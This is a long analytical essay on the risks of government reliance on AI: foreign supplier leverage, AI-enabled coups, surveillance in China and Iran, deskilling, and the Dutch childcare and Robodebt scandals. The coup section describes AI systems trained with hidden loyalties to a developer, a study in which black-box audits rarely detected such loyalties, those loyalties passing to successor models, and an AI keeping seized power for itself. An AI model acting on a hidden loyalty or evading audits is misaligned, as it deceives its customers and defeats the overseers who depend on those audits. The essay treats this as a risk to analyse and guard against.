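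In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause on tool use by its most capable models for safety reasons. Press reports treated the pause mainly as a halt to training, so the episode is weak evidence of what customers would lose. Under a similar restriction, a model in a benefits office could still explain the rules to an applicant, but it could not fetch her income record or pay her.

### Nationally controlled AI

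A state can respond to foreign leverage by building or running its own AI. Switzerland has shown that a small, rich country can do this. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose code, training data and weights anyone can inspect. No foreign company can withdraw it. But the developers trained it on chips from the American company Nvidia, and it is less capable than the leading commercial models. A state that relied on it would gain independence but lose some quality in the decisions the model helped to make.

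Matching the leading models would cost far more. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Each site would cost about €4 billion, more than 20 times the ceiling of the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic. The comparison is rough because a gigafactory would serve many users, but it shows why most states cannot afford to match the leading models alone. They would also have to keep paying, since both models and chips become outdated.

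Even wealthy states depend on foreign parts. The United Arab Emirates has its own AI companies, but in November 2025 one of them, G42, needed the US government's permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A state that controls its own model can still be cut off from foreign chips, but this takes effect more slowly than losing access to a foreign model. That is an improvement, because a government with two years to respond has options it wouldn't have overnight.

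A cheaper option is to download an open-weight model, which is a trained model that its developer publishes for others to run. Hugging Face downloaded one in July, the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The developer can stop releasing new versions but cannot switch off copies that users already have. The user still needs the chips and engineers to run the model, and has to check a model it did not train.

Moving every ministry onto one domestic model in one state data centre removes a foreign chokepoint, but it can also create a single point of failure that separate foreign suppliers did not. The data centre that burned in Daejeon belonged to the South Korean state, and no foreign supplier could have switched it off. A national model is therefore safer as one of several, with exit plans and regular tests of switching between them, than as a compulsory replacement for all the others. This arrangement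 costs more than a single system, and a finance ministry may find it hard to justify until a supplier withdraws.

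## How automation could let a small group seize or keep power

A national model protects a government from foreign suppliers, but it also adds to the power of whoever controls it at home. Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. If AI systems did that work, a president, a general or the head of an AI company could seize or keep power with far fewer willing helpers.

### Why refusal matters

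A ruler who wants to jail an opponent unlawfully needs somebody to make the arrest and somebody else to guard the cell. Taking over a whole state requires many more people, and any of them may refuse, leak the plan or work slowly.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers went on strike. The rebels gave up within five days. In August 1991 plotters in Moscow sent tanks into the streets, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed after three days. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly were slow to act, and lawmakers voted against the decree within three hours. The special forces commander later testified that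 Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order.

The same dependence can bring down an elected government. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of Chile, where Salvador Allende's party won 44% of the vote in congressional elections in March 1973. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him, and he could do little to stop them.

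The fewer people an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that none of them will refuse. If an order needs 200 people and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If automation reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

The figures are only illustrative, because whether one person refuses depends partly on what their colleagues do. Soldiers who see another unit stand aside are more likely to do the same, and soldiers who see a comrade punished for it are less likely to. A few refusals also may not stop an order. If stopping it took ten refusals out of 200, the order would go ahead about 99% of the time even without automation. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the troops went in.

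People's refusal to follow orders is an unreliable protection against a small group seizing or keeping power, and it works best when it spreads. If machines let ten people do the work of 200, the group could more easily choose loyal people, watch them and reward them, so a refusal would be less likely to start.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case that AI could remove this protection. It concerns AI that can match or outdo skilled people at tasks such as fighting, hacking and planning, far beyond the abilities of the agents that renew trade licences in Ajman. The paper describes three ways a small group could use such AI, each with different requirements.

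A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. The leader would need systems that can do the work, including using force, and the authority to deploy them. Legislators, judges and other officers would also have to accept that the systems answer to an individual instead of to an office bound by law. A leader might justify this by saying that it speeds up command in an emergency. Because the loyalty is open, opponents have a chance to object before the soldiers and officials are replaced.

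An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its customer but actually serves somebody involved in building it. The plotter needs access to the model's training and a way past the customer's tests, and the customer must then give the system enough power to matter. An outside attacker who could tamper with training might use the same route. If the model later helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested whether audits could detect hidden loyalties in models deliberately trained to have them. Auditors who could only question the models detected few of the loyalties, even when they knew whom a model favoured. Checks of the training data reliably found the samples that had created the loyalty, but an army that buys a finished model may never see that data.

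The remaining route is exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the next system before its release and gradually use it to gain power. They would need a large lead over rivals, enough computing power to run many copies, and weak oversight inside the company. They would also have to turn good plans and stolen secrets into control of ministries and troops, and the scenario is least convincing on this step. A lead of a few months might not give them enough time. However, a company may have good safety reasons to restrict a dangerous model to a few people, which would also give those people exclusive access.

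A reader objected in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI, because he would have few people left to control it. A system with its own aims could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes a reckless plotter's attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

### A small group with an ordinary switch

Automation can help a small group seize or keep power even if the AI is not superhuman. In the imaginary benefits office, an official who wanted to stop payments to an opposition district would once have needed dozens of caseworkers to reject valid claims. After the office hands approvals to AI agents, one person with permission to edit a rule could stop the payments overnight.

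During the pandemic, a colour code on people's phones in China determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, when depositors who had lost access to their savings planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, their codes turned red. The city's discipline commission later counted 1,317 affected depositors and punished five officials. Without the code, the officials would have needed police to find and stop those people one at a time, and some of the police might have sympathised with them.

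The health code was a simple system that needed little AI, but it linked health records, identity and permission to move, which made it useful for a purpose its designers had not announced. When the misuse became public, the officials lost their posts or received other penalties. They still faced some restraint, but it came from their superiors and an angry public after the misuse had happened.

### How integration might stabilise a regime

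Automation could threaten control of the state, but it could also make that control more secure for whoever already has it. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. A dictator who could replace his generals with machines that obeyed him would therefore remove the greatest threat to his rule.

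*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could secure permanent loyalty from AI much more easily. It also notes that better surveillance could catch a group plotting a coup, which would help democracies too. A state can be stable, in the sense of being safe from disloyalty and coups, and still treat its citizens terribly.

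The best evidence on AI and unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. They used the contracts to identify the facial-recognition systems that local police had bought.

Police bought more of these systems in the quarter after unrest, so places with a lot of AI would also be places with a lot of protest. Because this would make a direct comparison misleading, the researchers relied on the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether protests also break out in a given prefecture (an administrative area below a province). The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of weather measures that best predicted unrest, then tested whether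 weather that favours protest had a smaller effect where police already had more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The same increase in AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose because well-run or modern prefectures were calmer.

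The result is good but imprecise evidence that police AI reduced visible unrest. In the simplest version of the test, the main estimate is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual thresholds. The police's earlier purchases were also not random, unlike the weather. The unrest data come from news reports in a country that censors news, although the researchers found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of events. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

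A year after buying the technology, Chinese police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. A state that needs fewer patrol officers has fewer who might refuse to disperse a crowd. The firms that won contracts after local unrest also wrote more software, for businesses as well as governments, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments may therefore be able to buy technology that China's police have tested.

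China is still far from governing without people. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, social control there rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. Slower hiring shrinks that network slightly, but it still depends on thousands of people following orders.

### What an automated state may fail to notice

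People may protest less and still have the same grievances. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could leave an autocrat with a worse understanding of society. Every government has to find out whether its policies work. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties tell the government about its mistakes. An autocrat silences these people and has to rely on officials, who may report what he hopes to hear because they want promotion.

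Machine learning can make this worse, because it learns from the records those officials produce. If police arrest mostly members of a disfavoured group, a model trained on arrest records will mark that group as dangerous. Police then watch the group more closely and arrest more of its members, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. In a democracy the group can protest or go to court with some hope of success, but under an autocrat the error may persist until the group's resentment turns into unrest.

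Software that automatically deletes complaints can also remove them before anyone in government learns from them. Chinese censors had long left some online grumbling alone, and in 2013 researchers suspected that the leadership found it informative.

Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims", and the essay did not test them. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) reports on a test of a closely related idea by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. People who fear punishment avoid writing what they think, so the model had few examples of real dissent to learn from. Adding more censored posts hardly improved it. Adding posts by Chinese-language users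 of Twitter, who could write more freely, improved it considerably.

The more a state represses, the less useful its data is for training an AI, which Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) agrees that foreign posts can only partly solve this problem. Large language models may have reduced it since, because their developers train them on text from many countries, but Yang's test does not cover that. The test measured how well a model recognises sensitive posts, and a leader can misjudge the public for many other reasons.

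*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes another difficulty, the "autocrat's calibration dilemma", which more data would not remove. Suppose a system looks for ten real plotters among a million people and is right 99% of the time about plotters and innocent people alike. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter. If the police arrest everyone flagged, they create thousands of new enemies, but if they raise the threshold to flag fewer people, they miss more plotters.

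A better model would shorten the list, and Anastasopoulos and Lian probably go too far in saying that no improvement could solve the problem. With an error rate of one in a million for innocent people, the police would arrest about one innocent person by mistake. But people who know what the system looks for will change their behaviour, which makes such accuracy hard to reach and even harder to maintain. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when police already have a suspect and only need to identify him.

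### Can order now lead to a larger failure later?

Beraja and colleagues and their critics could both be right, because they describe different periods. Facial recognition might prevent a protest this month while the grievance behind it keeps growing. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for people hiding their real views under pressure. If everyone pretends to be content, both the government and the people who are unhappy believe that few others are. A small incident can then show people how many others agree with them, as happened in East Germany in 1989, long before governments had such AI.

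Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the end of China's zero-Covid policy as a modern case. Health codes and lockdowns kept order for almost three years, while grievances grew over quarantines that people could not appeal. In November 2022, protests spread to several cities, where crowds held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the controls.

The case supports part of their argument. Surveillance did not prevent a national protest, and the government changed a central policy within weeks. But people would have hated long lockdowns whatever technology the government used, and a more contagious variant was already making the policy impractical. The regime survived without obvious lasting damage, and police later used their records to find some of the protesters.

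Iran's government had installed AI cameras to enforce the dress code for women, but many women defied them. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government stayed in power by having its forces shoot protesters, and may have killed more than 30,000. AI had not prevented the uprising, and too few of the armed men refused to shoot. A ruler could conclude that he still needs such men, or that he should replace them with machines before the next uprising.

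A reader who replied to Farrell fairly objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, mostly without good data about public opinion. A loyal elite, close ties between party and army, and a weak civil society may matter more than any model's predictions. No regime is known to have fallen because AI misled its leaders. The evidence that AI can reduce protest in the short term is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes a larger failure later. To settle the matter, a study would have to follow the same places for many years and find out what people there privately think, which repression makes difficult.

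### AI that obeys the law

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could also train it to refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Law-Following AI*, especially for agents that exercise government power. Of the 200 people in the earlier calculation, about four would refuse on average. If 200 copies of one model did the work, probably either all of them would refuse or none would. A model that reliably recognised unlawful orders could therefore stop a coup, perhaps even the one against Allende, more surely than human soldiers could. Plotters also could not coerce it by threatening relatives, as they can with soldiers.

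A mistake in the model's training is much more serious because every copy shares it. A plotter who found one argument that the model accepted could use it on every copy.

Someone also has to decide whether an order is lawful. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a grave emergency, and President Yoon Suk Yeol said he faced one when he did so in December 2024. The Constitutional Court removed him from office over the declaration four months later, but the soldiers at the National Assembly had to decide that night. An AI model in their place could have treated the decree as valid until a court ruled, and might then have cleared the chamber before legislators voted to lift martial law. Or it could have judged the decree unlawful by itself, which would give a machine the power to overrule a head of state.

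Letting the president's own lawyers decide which orders a military AI system should refuse would offer little protection against the president. If the developer decides during training, an unelected company sets limits on the armed forces, which the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic. Generals fighting a lawful war and generals planning a coup both have good reason to want a system that carries out every order immediately.

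Courts and legislatures have a better claim to decide which orders an automated system should obey, but only where they are independent. A ruler who controls parliament can make repression lawful before he orders it, and a system designed to obey the law would then carry it out. Even in a democracy, an objection from a court or parliament has to reach the system. In most coups the plotters try to seize the means of communication early, so they would have good reason to block or forge such messages.

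## How the loss of human skills and manual procedures slows recovery

When a state replaces officials with machines, it loses people who could do the work if the machines stop, as well as people who might refuse an unlawful order. After a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, crews restored it within hours because they still knew how to operate substations by hand. A state that automated a service ten years ago may have few people left who can run it manually.

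### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, describes industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare and difficult cases. The operator therefore loses the routine work that used to provide practice.

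Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators need this practice when they take over from an automated system, because the usual actions may not work on a process that has already gone wrong.

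An operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no time for that.

Asking an operator to watch the computer doesn't help much, because even a highly motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make the operator write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

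Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. If a benefits office automates its approvals and a tenth of its caseworkers leave each year (a hypothetical rate), about 59% of those who used to decide claims will remain after five years and 35% after ten. Bainbridge's paper does not estimate how quickly skills fade in the people who stay.

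### Automation bias, skill loss and removal

Skill loss matters when the machine is off and staff have to work without it. A caseworker may no longer remember, for example, which documents prove that a tenant has moved. Automation bias, or trusting a machine's advice too readily, is a different problem because it does harm while the machine is running. A caseworker who signs a wrong refusal because the software proposed it may still be able to decide the claim herself. A service can also lose its fallback while people keep their skills, if the office has dismissed its caseworkers, stopped printing the claim form or closed the counter where people handed it in.

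Automation bias can lead to skill loss. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, attributes this loss to many separate decisions to rely on a machine, each of which may be reasonable. A second reviewer may catch some of the errors caused by automation bias, and practice may restore a lost skill, but neither will reopen an office that has closed.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known field evidence of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The centres then used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed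 more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline was about as large after adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

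Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. Busier clinics or different patients may therefore explain part of the decline. The doctors may also have lost skill that the software only partly made up for.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

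| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced. But the less experienced doctors had well over a year more practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill, and some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors had not measurably improved with the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

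Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. That would only partly help a public service, because its backlog starts to grow on the first day of an outage.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

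### Experiments on learning with AI

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, though so far they have mostly used short, simple tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some online participants had an AI model that would answer fraction problems on request. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used AI solved 57% of them, while those who had always worked alone solved 74%.

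Part of that gap may have arisen because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants stay in. When they repeated the experiment and tested everyone's ability beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Participants who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. The experiment also involved only fifteen minutes of fraction problems, with no penalty for giving up, so it is weak evidence about an official with ten years' experience.

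Bainbridge worried that later generations would never learn the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews two recent experiments on learning with AI, which had opposite results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. In both experiments, people who used AI to understand the material did better than people who let it do the work.

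*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people's later performance depended more on how much they kept reasoning independently than on how often they asked for help. When an office's AI agents decide all the ordinary claims, its staff have very little of that reasoning left to do.

### Lost expertise at the American tax agency

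A government can lose expertise much faster by cutting staff. In March 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the IRS, the federal tax agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the departure of senior officials in 2025 caused a "loss of expertise and institutional knowledge" about what AI could and could not do for the agency. The IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Another team lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The agency had not identified the AI skills it needed, and a hiring freeze prevented it from recruiting.

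The employees resigned, retired, went on leave or lost their jobs during the cuts, not because of automation, so the case is evidence about removing staff rather than about skills fading through disuse. It also concerns people who build and supervise AI more than people who could work without it. But an agency needs both groups to recover from a failure, and they depend on each other. With fewer auditors, the IRS will complete fewer audits, and officials fear that it will then lack the data to retrain its models when tax law changes.

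GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) found that the IRS's performance that season was similar to earlier years. The agency took 16 days to process paper returns, which missed its 13-day goal but was quicker than the 20 days of 2024. However, some staff left only after the season had ended, and the audit warned of severe risks to future operations. Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration* reports that junior staff had to take over the tasks of senior IT staff who had left, and that the agency wants to go paperless. Going paperless may save money every year, but it could also leave taxpayers with no paper process to return to during an outage.

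### Disease reporting after the Daejeon fire

The Daejeon fire shut down South Korea's national system for reporting infectious diseases from 26 September to 28 October 2025, and the country had to improvise manual substitutes. Before the fire, hospitals and laboratories had sent their reports through an automatic electronic link. During the outage, the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency sorted the reports by urgency.

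Hospitals reported the most dangerous diseases, such as Middle East respiratory syndrome, through a telephone hotline. They reported others, including measles and hepatitis, by phone or fax to local health centres, where staff typed the essential facts into an online form that the agency had set up within 24 hours. Clinics that track common illnesses such as influenza uploaded weekly spreadsheets.

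These methods were good enough for counting cases. The online forms recorded 3,913 cases of the 21 diseases that the agency later checked, about 95% of the 4,098 in the restored official records. The largest gaps included hepatitis C, with 350 cases on the forms and 401 in the records. The agency thinks laboratories confirmed some of the missing cases later. It also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of totals, but the correlation could have been just as high if the forms had missed half the cases of every disease.

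The substitutes could not replace everything the system did. The forms left out names and other identifying details, so the agency could count cases but not identify patients. The agency had no measure of response times during the outage, and national totals cannot show whether it noticed local outbreaks late. Health centres also had to upload the official records afterwards, which took until 18 November.

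The substitutes were also not fully manual, because the forms ran on services from the technology companies Naver and Google. If the outage had disabled those services too, the agency would have needed another method, and it considered telephone and fax unworkable for the number of reports it expected. The number of cases was also small. The forms recorded about 120 a day for the diseases the agency checked, while a national payment or benefits service may handle many thousands.

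### How a backlog grows

Suppose a service receives 100,000 cases a day and its automated system is down for ten days. Staff can process a share m of the cases by hand, so the backlog at the end is

backlog = 100,000 × (1 − m) × 10

Once the system returns, it handles the normal load and has spare capacity for another 10,000 cases a day.

| Share processed by hand | Backlog after ten days | Days needed to clear it |
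|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400,000 | 40 |
| 10% | 900,000 | 90 |

The same ten-day outage therefore disrupts the service for 50 days in one case and 100 in the other. These figures are invented, and are based on the assumption that nobody makes mistakes or applies twice because their first application seems to have disappeared.

To process 60% of its caseload by hand, an office needs enough staff as well as the right skills. If one person can process 50 cases a day, the office needs 1,200 trained people to handle 60,000 cases a day, but only 200 to handle 10,000. A government that automated the service to save on wages probably does not have the additional 1,000 people.

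How long people wait also depends on the order in which staff take the cases. If staff process only 10% of cases by hand during the outage but always take the oldest case first, nobody waits more than about nine days, although almost everyone who applies in the next three months waits a little longer than usual. If the office puts new cases first to keep its daily figures looking normal, some people who applied during the outage will wait about 100 days, which could mean eviction for somebody who needs the money for rent.

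### Practice, drills and AI-assisted repair

Practice can preserve some of these skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals schedule work with the AI off and keep separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. If the imaginary service decided 1% of its cases by hand, each of 1,200 trained staff would get roughly one a day. That might be enough for them to remember the procedure, but probably not to stay fast enough to decide 50 a day.

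Changing the AI itself may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback prompting people to think about how they were using an assistant kept their later unaided performance close to that of people who had worked without AI, but did not raise it above that level.

Regulators can require drills, but operators can't rehearse for faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore recommended training them in general strategies, and thought it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A budget office could easily cut that training in the mistaken belief that operators who rarely step in don't need it.

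AI can also repair systems that few people still understand. The IRS is developing AI tools that read its old computer code, some in a 60-year-old language, explain what it does and draft a modern replacement. According to GAO, the agency expects to modernise sooner, possibly by years, and to need fewer staff who know the old languages. But somebody has to check that the new code calculates tax as the old code did, and those staff are among the best able to do so.

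Automation could also shorten the recovery. The backlog calculation assumed 10% spare capacity, which is plausible for an office staffed by people. Software with enough computing power might handle twice its normal load. It would then clear 900,000 cases in nine days and 400,000 in four, so good manual procedures would shorten the recovery after the outage by five days instead of 50.

That speed would not help anyone during the ten days of the outage. It also requires banks and the staff who handle unusual cases to keep up. If the outage began because the model was making wrong decisions, officials would have to understand the fault before they let it decide 900,000 cases at double speed. An AI repair tool that runs on the same cloud service as the failed system may also be unavailable.

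## How automated errors and service failures become political crises

Staff can usually clear a backlog of claims within months, but a government may need much longer to recover if the public concludes that it accused honest people of fraud and then denied doing so. Wrong decisions can continue for years before they cause a political crisis, while a loss of water or electricity can cause street protests within days.

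### Why a fraud detector can flag mostly honest people

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10 million claims, and 1% of them are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 90,000 fraudulent claims and 495,000 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

As in the autocrat's search for plotters, the reason is a low base rate, since very few of the claims are fraudulent. The table shows the effect of changing one of the assumptions.

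| Change | Claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 585,000 | 15% |
| The software catches all fraud | 595,000 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest claims | 139,500 | 65% |
| Only 0.1% of claims are fraudulent | 508,500 | 2% |

Making the software catch every fraudster, as a minister might demand, would not help the 495,000 honest claimants. A lower rate of false alarms would help them, as would a rule that a flag only prompts a caseworker to look at the file. But at half an hour per file, 585,000 checks would occupy about 180 people for a year. An agency that bought the software to save on staff may prefer to stop the payments and leave claimants to prove their innocence.

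If an automated system wrongly flagged about 500,000 claimants and one in ten appealed, a tribunal that could decide 10,000 cases a year would need about five years to hear them. Each claimant knows only her own case, and an official who corrects it may treat it as an isolated mistake. The agency has little reason to look for a pattern if the government has already counted the expected savings in its budget. When a court or a journalist exposes the pattern, the public asks who knew, and earlier denials can do as much political damage as the original fault. Scandals in the Netherlands and Australia developed in roughly this way.

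### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare. When the government designed the system in the early 2000s, it rejected advice to include a hardship clause. According to the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the argument against the clause was essentially that the benefits office would have to work like a machine and that exceptions would slow it down.

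In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch benefits using false addresses, and ministers demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The benefits office got €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum each year by reducing incorrect payments. A self-learning model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, selected applications for staff to check by hand. The data protection authority later found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory.

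Parents suffered most from how officials responded to the problems they found. If a signature was missing or a parent had not paid her full share of the childcare costs, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance, which she had usually already spent on childcare. The law did not explicitly require this. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised officials to assess each case individually, although he thought a stricter reading was arguable. Officials chose the stricter reading, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

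Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare provider, without first investigating each parent. Internally, they called this an "80% wrong, 20% right" approach. They accepted that some innocent families would suffer, but had no data to support the ratio.

Between 2012 and 2019, the office labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with intent or gross negligence. They could not get a repayment plan that matched their income and had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments. The office could also seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. The government later checked a sample and found that 94% of the labels in it were unjustified by current standards. That figure includes cases in which officials had recorded or explained their reasons badly, so it doesn't show that 94% of the people were innocent. In 2016 an internal memo proposed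 applying the label without any check to everyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The inquiry did not establish whether anyone acted on the memo.

The National Ombudsman published a critical report on one group of families in August 2017. The following month, members of parliament asked whether parents had suffered unnecessary harm, and the state secretary, Eric Wiebes, replied that there was no sign of it. He later called this answer "idiotic" when he spoke to the inquiry. Officials had not shown him a March 2017 memo that described the office's mistakes and recommended compensation. His successor also treated the case as isolated until 2019, when he learned that other families had received similar treatment.

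The inquiry reported in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the next month, as one member recalled in the debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021). But Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election in March 2021, and he returned to office. The scandal brought down a government but did not threaten the constitutional order. A later inquiry, summarised in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, held the cabinet, parliament and the courts responsible and warned that the underlying patterns persisted.

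### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which needed no machine learning, compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no work for 13 fortnights and received a benefit of A$500 in each. She correctly reported no income while on the benefit. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each of them. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a rule invented for this example), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her A$5,850 plus a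 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

An expert witness to the royal commission on Robodebt explained at Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to face this problem because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), shows that the scheme also made mistakes harder to correct. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases of mismatched income a year, but in September 2016 the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, began sending 20,000 notices a week. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. People had to explain income from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

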